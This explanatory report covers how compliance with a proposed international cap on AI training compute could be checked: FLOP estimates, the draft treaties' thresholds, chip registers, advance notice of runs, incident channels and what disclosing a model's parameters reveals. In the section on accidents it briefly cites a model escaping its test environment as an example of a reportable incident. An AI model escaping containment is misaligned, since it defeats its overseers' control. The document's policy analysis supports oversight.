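# Checking compliance with an international limit on AI training: reporting, disclosure and an oversight body

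## What would a treaty limit on AI training restrict?

A treaty limit on AI training is a proposed international rule that would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to produce an AI model. Researchers have published draft texts since 2023. The drafts set a cap and describe how to check that states and companies stay below it. An international organisation, which this report calls the oversight body, would do much of the checking. As of early December 2026, no such treaty was in force.

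An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a design for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. The design, called the architecture, sets how many layers of calculation there are, how large each one is, and how they connect. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is gibberish. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into words or parts of words (tokens), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use worked problems or human ratings instead of plain text, but they also work by shifting the parameters slightly. One continuous process of this kind is a training run, and a treaty would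 need rules for which runs to add together.

Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single addition or multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Training compute totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes it easy to forget that 10^24 is a hundred times 10^22.

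### Two ways to count the same run

An analyst can estimate training compute from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. The formula counts only active parameters because some architectures send each token through a small share of the total. A model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary model with 20 billion. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is an estimate because the formula leaves out some work, such as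 the comparisons between tokens in long texts.

The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 29,000 days. A thousand H100s would finish in 29 days, and sixteen would need about five years.

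Both counts have weaknesses. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, so the same month of chip time could provide twice as much training compute. But the two estimates draw on different records, one from the developer about its model and data and the other from the data centre about its chips. If the developer's records imply 10^23 FLOP and the data centre's imply 10^24, someone has to explain how the other nine tenths of the computation was used.

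### The thresholds in the drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", developers and users of a system would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", states would prohibit the system for both civilian and military purposes. These are starting values, and the parties would review the upper one at least once a year because dangerous systems are expected to need less computation as methods improve. The draft also explicitly bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use.

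Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) kept the upper figure and raised the lower one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI. Their draft would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips with more combined capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

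The hardware formula turns these figures into calendar time, at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip:

| Training compute | What the figure is | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Lower threshold, 2023 draft | 42 minutes | 2 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | Lower threshold, 2025 draft | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Upper threshold, both drafts | 29 days | 5 years |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 20 years |

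The 16-chip rule looks well matched to the prohibition, because a cluster that small would have to train one model for five years to reach the prohibited level. It does much less to enforce the lower threshold. Someone with 16 legal chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. The draft requires approval at that point, but no inspector would be in a position to check for it. The 2023 draft sets its lower threshold lower still, and a single H100 reaches it in a month.

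Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are above the cap, so new models would have to be trained with less compute than these models, which were already public in 2025. They expect a future model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable than a current one trained with the same amount, perhaps much more, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods.

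The drafts differ on how to treat models that already exist. The MIRI text would let people keep using them, since its prohibition applies to new training. Miotti's text covers "possession and use" of anything above the threshold. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's parameters, so on a literal reading every copy on a private server would be a violation, and copies of a file are much harder to find than halls full of chips. The same draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Large training runs mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit operations, so a literal reading would hardly count them, though a negotiator could fix this by changing one line.

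Scher and colleagues want a limit because they believe that nobody knows how to make AI safe once it is much more capable than humans, that building such an AI would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that learning to make it safe will take time, possibly decades. Opponents object that a limit would mean giving up the benefits of better AI, handing the lead to whichever country cheats, and giving governments intrusive powers over computing and research.

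Miotti and the MIRI group are worried about capability, and they would cap computation as a proxy for it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and the chips can be counted before they are used for training. Capability can be observed only once a model exists, and Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous model will appear. They acknowledge that their limit is a guess, set low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

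### Two kinds of checking, and what comes after

Under any of these schemes, states or companies would make declarations, which are formal reports to the oversight body of their chips, sites, training runs or models. Suppose an operator, the company or agency that runs a data centre, declares 1,000 chips and three training runs, each below 10^24 FLOP. This declaration could be misleading because one of the runs was larger than reported. Even if every figure is accurate, it could also be misleading because the operator might have a second building that it never mentioned.

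Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. To check correctness, an inspector can compare the declaration with a building, a log or a model. An inspector checking completeness has no such starting point, because whatever was left out is missing from the paperwork. Article V of Miotti's draft covers both. It requires a reporting procedure that allows verification at declared facilities and detection of "undeclared or secret facilities", but it leaves the method of detection to later negotiation.

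Scher and colleagues put great weight on completeness and insist on tracking down the chips that already exist. They argue that a modest number of missing old chips would still matter after new production dwarfed them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and hardly at all on their share of the world's stock. The worked example supports this, since a thousand hidden H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, however many millions of other chips are monitored. They also don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

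Verification means finding out whether a party has broken the limit, and enforcement is what the other parties do in response. Even effective verification doesn't by itself stop a party from breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues separate the two, and note that methods for catching secret violations do nothing against a state that breaks the rules openly. For that case they propose the usual escalating diplomacy and sanctions, and beyond those, unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

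A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so even a detection system that never failed might raise the alarm only after the violator had crossed the limit. Other states could still affect how far beyond the limit the run goes, since the same data centre would take about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues discuss a harsher option, scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep present-day AI in use. That may be the right choice, but it leaves enforcers very little time to respond.

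### Where the politics stood in late 2026

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China acting together, but it concedes that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two governments talk to each other about AI, but they have not agreed to any limit on training.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and created a regular dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the meeting as one without major breakthroughs. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. In the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions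 training.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi asked for coordination on security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this.

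Then, on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no further detail on what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, so the word could mean almost anything. The remark is less of a reversal than it sounds, because a leader can dislike global rules and still want a bargain with one rival. The MIRI draft would begin with a bargain between those two governments. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, however, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and the summit gave little reason to think otherwise. The next Trump–Xi meeting was due in mid-December,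 at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States restricts the supply of chips to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened those rules again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These export controls make training harder for China, but they do not cap the size of a training run there or in the United States.

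Some of the companies now want limits of a different kind. On 30 November Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, published principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could cap the computing power used to develop new capabilities, or block the training and deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and would let a regulator set the levels. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass humans, using a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories compute this score differently. That would make compliance difficult to inspect, because governments can agree far more easily on how many chips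 were in a data centre than on how capable the resulting model is.

A slowdown may not need a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they want China in the agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts a similar gap of six or seven months, but argues that a slower America would slow Chinese developers too, because they keep pace partly by learning from American models and methods. Without that help, it estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could cap training at home and keep its lead without foreign inspectors in any country's data centres.

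## What would have to be reported, to whom and how often?

Before inspectors can check anything, the oversight body has to know which chips exist, where they are, and what people plan to train on them. Between them, the drafts call for an initial inventory, advance notice of large training runs, regular updates, and reports of accidents or suspected cheating.

In the MIRI draft, the state is responsible for reporting even when a private company owns the chips. The company would report to its own government under national law, and the government would report to the oversight body. If a report never arrives, the other parties can't tell at first whether the company hid something from its government or the government hid something from them.

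### The inventory of chips and sites

Under the text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to file a register of every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. The register would have to give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. The connections matter because chips exchange far more data during training than when running a finished model, so a fast network suggests that a cluster can be used for training. Within the same 120 days, the state would also have to bring these clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach.

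Three servers with eight H100s each are enough to count as a cluster if they are in the same building. The owner can't avoid this by moving them to three buildings, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold.

The larger a gap in the register, the more likely it is to be deliberate. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a well-funded university lab owns about 16 H100s. If a register omits 24 chips in a physics department, the most likely explanation is that nobody asked the department about them, whereas leaving out a hall with 100,000 chips would be a deliberate choice.

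Scher and colleagues also consider a staged deadline, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 for those above 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller sites. This would match the work to what intelligence services can check at each stage, but it would give owners of smaller clusters longer to hide them. Even under the single 120-day deadline, a thousand H100s could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap, before anyone had to list them. The ban on such training would already apply, but the oversight body wouldn't yet know where the chips were.

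The equivalent duty in Miotti's draft is a single sentence, the second paragraph of Article V. States would report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The text sets no deadline, no interval for updates and no number for "large". It defines advanced hardware as chips capable of building a system above the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in a month. Nearly any AI chip would therefore qualify, so the scope of the duty depends on what counts as a large concentration. A state could leave out a site with 5,000 chips and claim that it hadn't considered the site large. Article V also doesn't require advance notice of training runs.

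### Notice before a training run

Article IV of the MIRI draft covers training and exists in two versions. The earlier one is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The later one, by Scher and colleagues, is stricter.

Suppose France has joined the agreement, and a French company wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take about three days on 1,000 H100s. That is a tenth of the cap and ten times the reporting threshold.

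France has to report the training run before it starts. In the earlier version, this applies to any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the report must contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The code specifies the model and the training procedure, so a reviewer can check whether the estimate is plausible. The oversight body can ask for any further documents.

Its staff also get supervised, logged access to all the data, with safeguards against copying, and they can refuse the run if the access is inadequate. Scher and colleagues would make the training data part of the report itself, though inspectors could read data and code at the training site but not take any data away.

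Developers sometimes adjust a training run while it is under way, so the oversight body would approve a set of small changes in advance. The company would report any of these changes when it made them.

France then waits for the oversight body to respond. Under the earlier version, a run is approved automatically if the body hasn't responded after 30 days. The body can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, and a state can appeal against excessive delay. Automatic approval protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but if the body were overwhelmed, it would approve runs that nobody had reviewed. It might well be overwhelmed, because 1,000 H100s can complete three runs of 10^22 FLOP in a day.

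Scher and colleagues dropped the rule that silence counts as approval. Their draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the training site and to approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must also verify that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. MIRI kept the requirement for both approvals in its summary of May 2026. The French company would need an inspector from each country to come to its data centre before it could start its three days of training. The United States and China could each block any medium-sized run in any member state. However, the oversight body may make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and can presume approval for them.

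During the run, the oversight body can request checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves along the way. After the run, it can request the finished model. Neither version sets a schedule for these requests, leaving the details to an annex that has yet to be written. If the checkpoints reveal worrying capabilities, the oversight body can order a pause.

The two versions also differ on who sees the reports. In the earlier one, the oversight body keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. In the later one, it passes everything it receives to the United States and China so that each can run its own checks. This gives the two governments a reason to trust the system, though companies from other countries have reason to dislike having their information shared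 with both.

A developer can miss the reporting deadline innocently. One who planned a run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, liked the results and kept going past 10^22 would already be late, because the report is due before the run begins. Failing to report at all could be far more serious. Under Scher and colleagues' definitions, AI development is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence if the oversight body hasn't authorised it and it violates the limits in Article IV. States may respond to such development with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. Read strictly, the presumption could cover an unreported translation model trained at a tenth of the cap. A narrower reading would apply it only to runs above the prohibited levels, and negotiators would be wise to specify that in the agreement.

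*Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, describes a way to make omissions harder. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power would give the developer access to its chips only after checking that the notice had been given. This works only when the developer and the chip owner are different companies, because a developer with its own data centre would be checking its own notice. The brief does not treat self-reporting as a substitute for outside verification.

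### Regular updates

Each state would have to send the oversight body an updated chip register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay in the register as working chips until the oversight body had arranged to certify their destruction.

Together, these rules let the oversight body do a simple piece of accounting:

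chips now = chips at the last update + arrivals − departures − certified destruction

Suppose a site had 1,000 chips in January, then received 200, sent 50 elsewhere and had 10 destroyed under supervision. It should have 1,140 in April. If an inspector counts 1,115, then 25 chips are missing, which is more than anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. The operator can't account for them by saying they were faulty and someone threw them out. Inspectors can also check arrivals and departures against other sites' registers, because every chip that leaves one declared site should arrive at another.

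A late update is more suspicious than a late first inventory, because by then the state has already located its chips and only has to record what changed. But even a complete register, updated on time, does not show what the chips did. A thousand H100s could finish three runs of 10^24 FLOP between updates. The draft therefore also provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites, where operators may have to declare the work their chips perform.

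The wording on transfers should be reconsidered because it covers any planned transfer of AI chips, and the draft defines AI chips to include graphics processors in general. Taken literally, it would make a student wait two weeks for international approval to sell a second-hand graphics card. The notes to the same article describe a much lighter requirement for loose chips, with "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and no formal registration of every sale.

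*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Development above a compute threshold could go ahead unless government AI safety institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to ensure a pause. Regular information would come from cloud providers, who would report how much computing power each customer used, and from buyers and sellers of AI hardware, who would report their transactions. Cloud providers would also have to establish who their customers are, much as banks do.

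These reports have an advantage over a developer's own, because a compute provider has less reason to hide a customer's training run than the customer does. A customer who declares 10^23 FLOP but rents enough chip time for 10^24 would have to explain the difference. But if a customer spread a run over several providers, each would see only its own part, and no provider would report on a firm that trains on its own chips. Scholefield and colleagues do not say how often the reports are due, or whether the "designated authority" that receives them is national or international. Their treaty also relies heavily on safety institutes, and they noted in early 2025 that China had no official national one, though five Chinese institutions together covered similar functions.

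Scher and colleagues suggest starting more gently, with the United States and China exchanging confidential disclosures once a year, well before any cap. These would describe the purpose and capabilities of each high-consequence AI system, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the models' parameters or algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before major training runs. Because those runs would not yet be limited, neither government would have much to lose by disclosing them.

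### Accidents and suspected breaches

An accident report describes harm or a near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment, while a breach report describes a broken rule. One event can require both reports, but an honest developer can have an accident well below the cap, and a secret run above it may cause no accident.

Miotti's draft would have states report anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against itself. States would also set up a hotline between leaders and a similar channel through which civilian developers would have to share evidence of dangerous development or suspected violations.

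Scher and colleagues set a timetable for resolving suspicions. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it and sends copies to the leadership of the oversight body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, and Scher and colleagues say that even five may be too many. Their concern is reasonable, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, 17 times the cap. Missing the 36-hour deadline would be hard to excuse, since an acknowledgement requires no investigation.

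States would also have to report their own failures. A government that discovered a run above the thresholds would have to stop it and inform the oversight body, and the run could resume only with approval. Reporting the run before anyone else notices it suggests that the national authorities are doing their job, whereas the same run would look much worse if a foreign intelligence service found it first.

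Whistleblowers are the one source in the MIRI draft that doesn't have to go through a government. Employees, contractors, suppliers and officials could report directly to the oversight body, anonymously if necessary. The draft would void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented this and oblige states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Whistleblowers are probably the best chance of learning about a state that lies in all its own reports. But they would have to take a great risk, so a year without any whistleblower reports wouldn't show that nobody had cheated.

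### What developers already have to report

Several governments already require reports from AI developers, and one international organisation collects them voluntarily.

| Rule | What triggers a report | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with a model trained above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
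| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China's filing rules | Launch of a public AI service that could influence opinion | Algorithm details within ten working days of launch | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| OECD framework for the G7 Hiroshima Process | Nothing; participation is voluntary | Annual updates encouraged | OECD, which publishes the reports |

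The EU rule comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. A provider planning a run above 10^25 FLOP already knows it will cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period can begin before training does. The Act separately requires documentation of a model's architecture. California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

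If states adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the EU threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26 would be too high to help, because no new model within the cap would reach them. China's rules don't use a compute threshold. They apply when a service is launched publicly, so a model that a laboratory trains and keeps to itself can go unreported. None of these laws requires an inventory of chips.

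In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary, Lee and Hedlin argue that leading developers in the United States and China do not provide the information that the two countries' planned incident channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September contains no duty to report to regulators and no reporting deadlines. China has much stronger authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Lee and Hedlin add that some of these agencies lack the technical staff to judge advanced models. A Chinese declaration to an oversight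 body would have to draw on several agencies.

The United States moved toward a similar reporting system in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having companies include their plans for the next six months. The proposal also covered clusters with a peak performance above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. That is roughly 6,000 times the cluster size at which reporting would begin under the MIRI draft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

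The OECD's framework comes closest to regular reporting to an international body. Developers publicly answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and govern themselves. The questionnaire does not cover a register of chips or a list of training runs. Participation is voluntary, so one can infer very little from a missing report. The framework would be useful to a treaty mainly as experience with a common form that companies in different countries have agreed to fill in.

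### A sample declaration

The declaration below is for an imaginary operator with 1,000 H100s and one planned run just under the cap. The entries on location, chips, connections, code, data and total FLOP come from the MIRI draft. The other entries are additions that would make cross-checking easier. An "outside source" is a record held by someone other than the developer or operator.

| Field | Sample entry | Possible outside source | Checkable from outside? |
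|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates and floor plan | Satellite images, building permits | Yes |
| Chips | 1,000 H100s, serial numbers attached | Sales records of maker and distributor | Yes |
| Connections | Type and speed of network | Equipment suppliers' invoices | Partly |
| Chips moved since last update | 200 received, none sent | Register of the sending site | Yes |
| Average power use | 1.4 megawatts | Electricity company | Yes |
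| Dates of the run | 1 to 28 March | Electricity company | Partly |
| Estimated total | 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Upper limit from chips and dates | Partly |
| Parameters | 200 billion, 20 billion active | None | No |
| Training text | 8 trillion tokens | None | No |
| Training code | Available at the site | None | No |
| Training data | Available at the site | Data suppliers, for purchased data | Partly |
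| Purpose | Translation | None | No |
| Other sites of this operator | None | Sales records, intelligence | Partly |

Outside sources are most useful when the declaring state doesn't control them. A government that wanted to hide a training run could pressure its electricity company, and perhaps a chip distributor, more easily than a manufacturer abroad. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so for most countries the best sales records are foreign. But China is building its own supply chain, and for chips made in Chinese factories, the register and the sales records would both come from China.

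The fields that an outsider can check mostly describe the hardware. For those that describe the model, the outsider has to rely on the developer's word until someone examines the model or the training record. This matters most for runs close to the cap. The operator's estimate of 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. If they achieve 50%, the same 1,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 28 days, and the run breaks the limit. The chip register, sales records and dates would be identical in both cases.

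## What does disclosing a model's parameters and architecture prove?

An oversight body that doubted a declaration could ask the developer to disclose the model's parameters and architecture. "Disclosing the parameters" can mean stating how many there are or handing over their values, which amounts to handing over the finished model. With both the values and the architecture, a reviewer could calculate roughly how much computation each training token required. But the reviewer couldn't calculate the total without also knowing how many tokens the developer used, which this disclosure wouldn't show.

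### One model, two totals

A model with 70 billion parameters, all active for every token, requires 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, at six operations per active parameter. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the cap of 10^24 in the MIRI draft. To stay under the cap, the developer would have to stop at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The two versions would have identical entries on a form that covers only size and design. They have the same layers and connections, and each fills a 140-gigabyte file when stored at two bytes per parameter. The sizes match because training changes the values of the parameters without adding any.

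The parameter count is stronger evidence when a model is very small or very large. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, eleven times as many as in the example, so a violation is unlikely. An ordinary model with 10 trillion parameters would reach the cap after only 17 billion tokens. Hardly anyone would train such a large model on so little text, so its size alone would be strong evidence of a violation. Most disputes would be about models between these sizes.

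Even the amount of computation per token is uncertain, because developers can shrink a model during or after training by removing some of its parts. If a 70-billion-parameter model had 140 billion parameters for most of its training, each token in that period took twice as much computation as the finished design would indicate.

### What each level of disclosure adds

| What the developer discloses | What a reviewer can calculate or test | What remains open |
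|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Cost per token, if all parameters are active | Active parameters, tokens |
| Full architecture | The number of parameters, the active share, the extra cost of long texts | Tokens |
| Training code and settings | The number of tokens the developer planned to use | Whether the developer ran the code as written |
| Supervised access to the finished model | Its abilities, the computation it needs per token in use | How the developer produced it |
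| The model itself | The exact count, and any test the reviewer can think of | Tokens, apart from rough estimates |

A reviewer who has the full architecture can check the declared parameter count by recalculating it. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with 850 million parameters each, the layers account for 68 billion. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back might hold another 2 billion. If a developer declared 35 billion parameters for this design, the reviewer could tell without a site visit that the figure was an arithmetic error or a false statement.

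The architecture also helps the reviewer estimate the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which the simple formula omits. Suppose each layer of this model represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers. If the developer trains on texts of about 8,000 tokens, the comparisons add roughly 8% to the total. That would raise a run from 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP under the simple formula to about 1.04 × 10^24, which is over the cap. With texts of 130,000 tokens, the comparisons would more than double the total. The reviewer would therefore also need the length of the training texts, which is a training setting and not part of the architecture.

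Training code and settings usually specify how many tokens the model processes at each step and how many steps there are. With 4 million tokens per step, 600,000 steps make 2.4 trillion tokens. Raising the number of steps to 3.75 million would make 15 trillion, with no other change to the code. Code is therefore good evidence of what a developer planned to do but much weaker evidence of what they did, because they may have run a different version from the one they gave the reviewer.

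Supervised access lets a reviewer test what the finished model can do, how fast it runs and how much computation it needs, while the developer keeps control of the file. The tests are worthless if the developer substitutes a weaker model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested running the test inside a secured part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would then check that the code and parameters match those the developer uses in training or for its customers. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

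A reviewer who receives the model itself can count the parameters directly and repeat any test without the developer watching. But the file contains only the final parameter values, with no record of how the developer arrived at them, so it doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on. The developer also loses its most valuable trade secret, which is a lot to give up for evidence that lacks this number.

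Many companies publish the finished model but keep the training code and data to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a university institute in Abu Dhabi released six models in September 2026 with their parameters, code, training data and methodology. Someone with that package could estimate the training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the published data, though they would still have to trust that the institute had published all of the data and reported how often it used each part.

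### Total and active parameters

Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts and leaves the rest idle. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion, about one-sixteenth, are active for any one token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 5 trillion tokens. The training compute, calculated from the active parameters, is 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the cap. A reviewer who mistakenly used all 1 trillion parameters would get 3 × 10^25 FLOP and accuse the developer of exceeding the cap thirtyfold. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If all 1 trillion parameters were active and the developer declared only 32 billion as active, a run that used thirty times the cap would look legal.

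The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers, has a field for the total number of parameters but none for the number of active parameters. A developer might mention the active number in the general description of the design, for which the form recommends 100 words.

A reviewer can estimate the number of active parameters from another field on the same form, where developers have to report the computation their model needs for a stated task, such as producing 100,000 tokens. Running a finished model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the reviewer can divide the reported figure for that task by 200,000. A model with 32 billion active parameters would need about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP, and one with 1 trillion would need about 2 × 10^17. With supervised access, the reviewer could measure the computation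 instead of relying on the reported figure.

This works for the model as it runs now, but the developer could have set the router to select more experts per token during training. The finished file would have the same size and layout either way, so the reviewer would also need the training settings.

### Checking the figures against each other

To calculate total training compute from the compute per token, the reviewer needs the number of tokens, or enough information about the hardware to estimate the total separately. The table below compares two runs of the 70-billion-parameter model: a compliant run just under the cap and a run on the full 15 trillion tokens. It assumes H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment.

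| | 2.3 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-days (one chip working for one day) | 28,000 | 182,000 |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 28 days | 6 months |
| Electricity | 940 megawatt-hours | 6,100 megawatt-hours |

A developer who trained on 15 trillion tokens and wanted to declare 2.3 trillion would have to change every row, because changing only the token count would leave 182,000 chip-days unexplained.

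Some combinations of declared figures are impossible. Suppose a developer declares 2.3 trillion tokens and 9,000 chip-days. Even at their full 16-bit peak, H100s could perform only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, which is less than the run needed. The developer may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic or left some chips out, and the reviewer can ask which.

Other combinations of declared figures are odd but possible. If the developer declares 60,000 chip-days, the chips could have processed 4.9 trillion tokens. Hardware failures or a slow network could explain the gap between that and the declared number of tokens. A reviewer would ask for logs of the failures before assuming that the developer had lied, because large training runs do run into ordinary technical problems.

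For example, in 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). On the H100 assumptions above, that much training would take about 580,000 kilowatt-hours, which is within the reported range. Older chips would have needed more electricity for the same arithmetic, so a proper check would also require knowing the type of chip.

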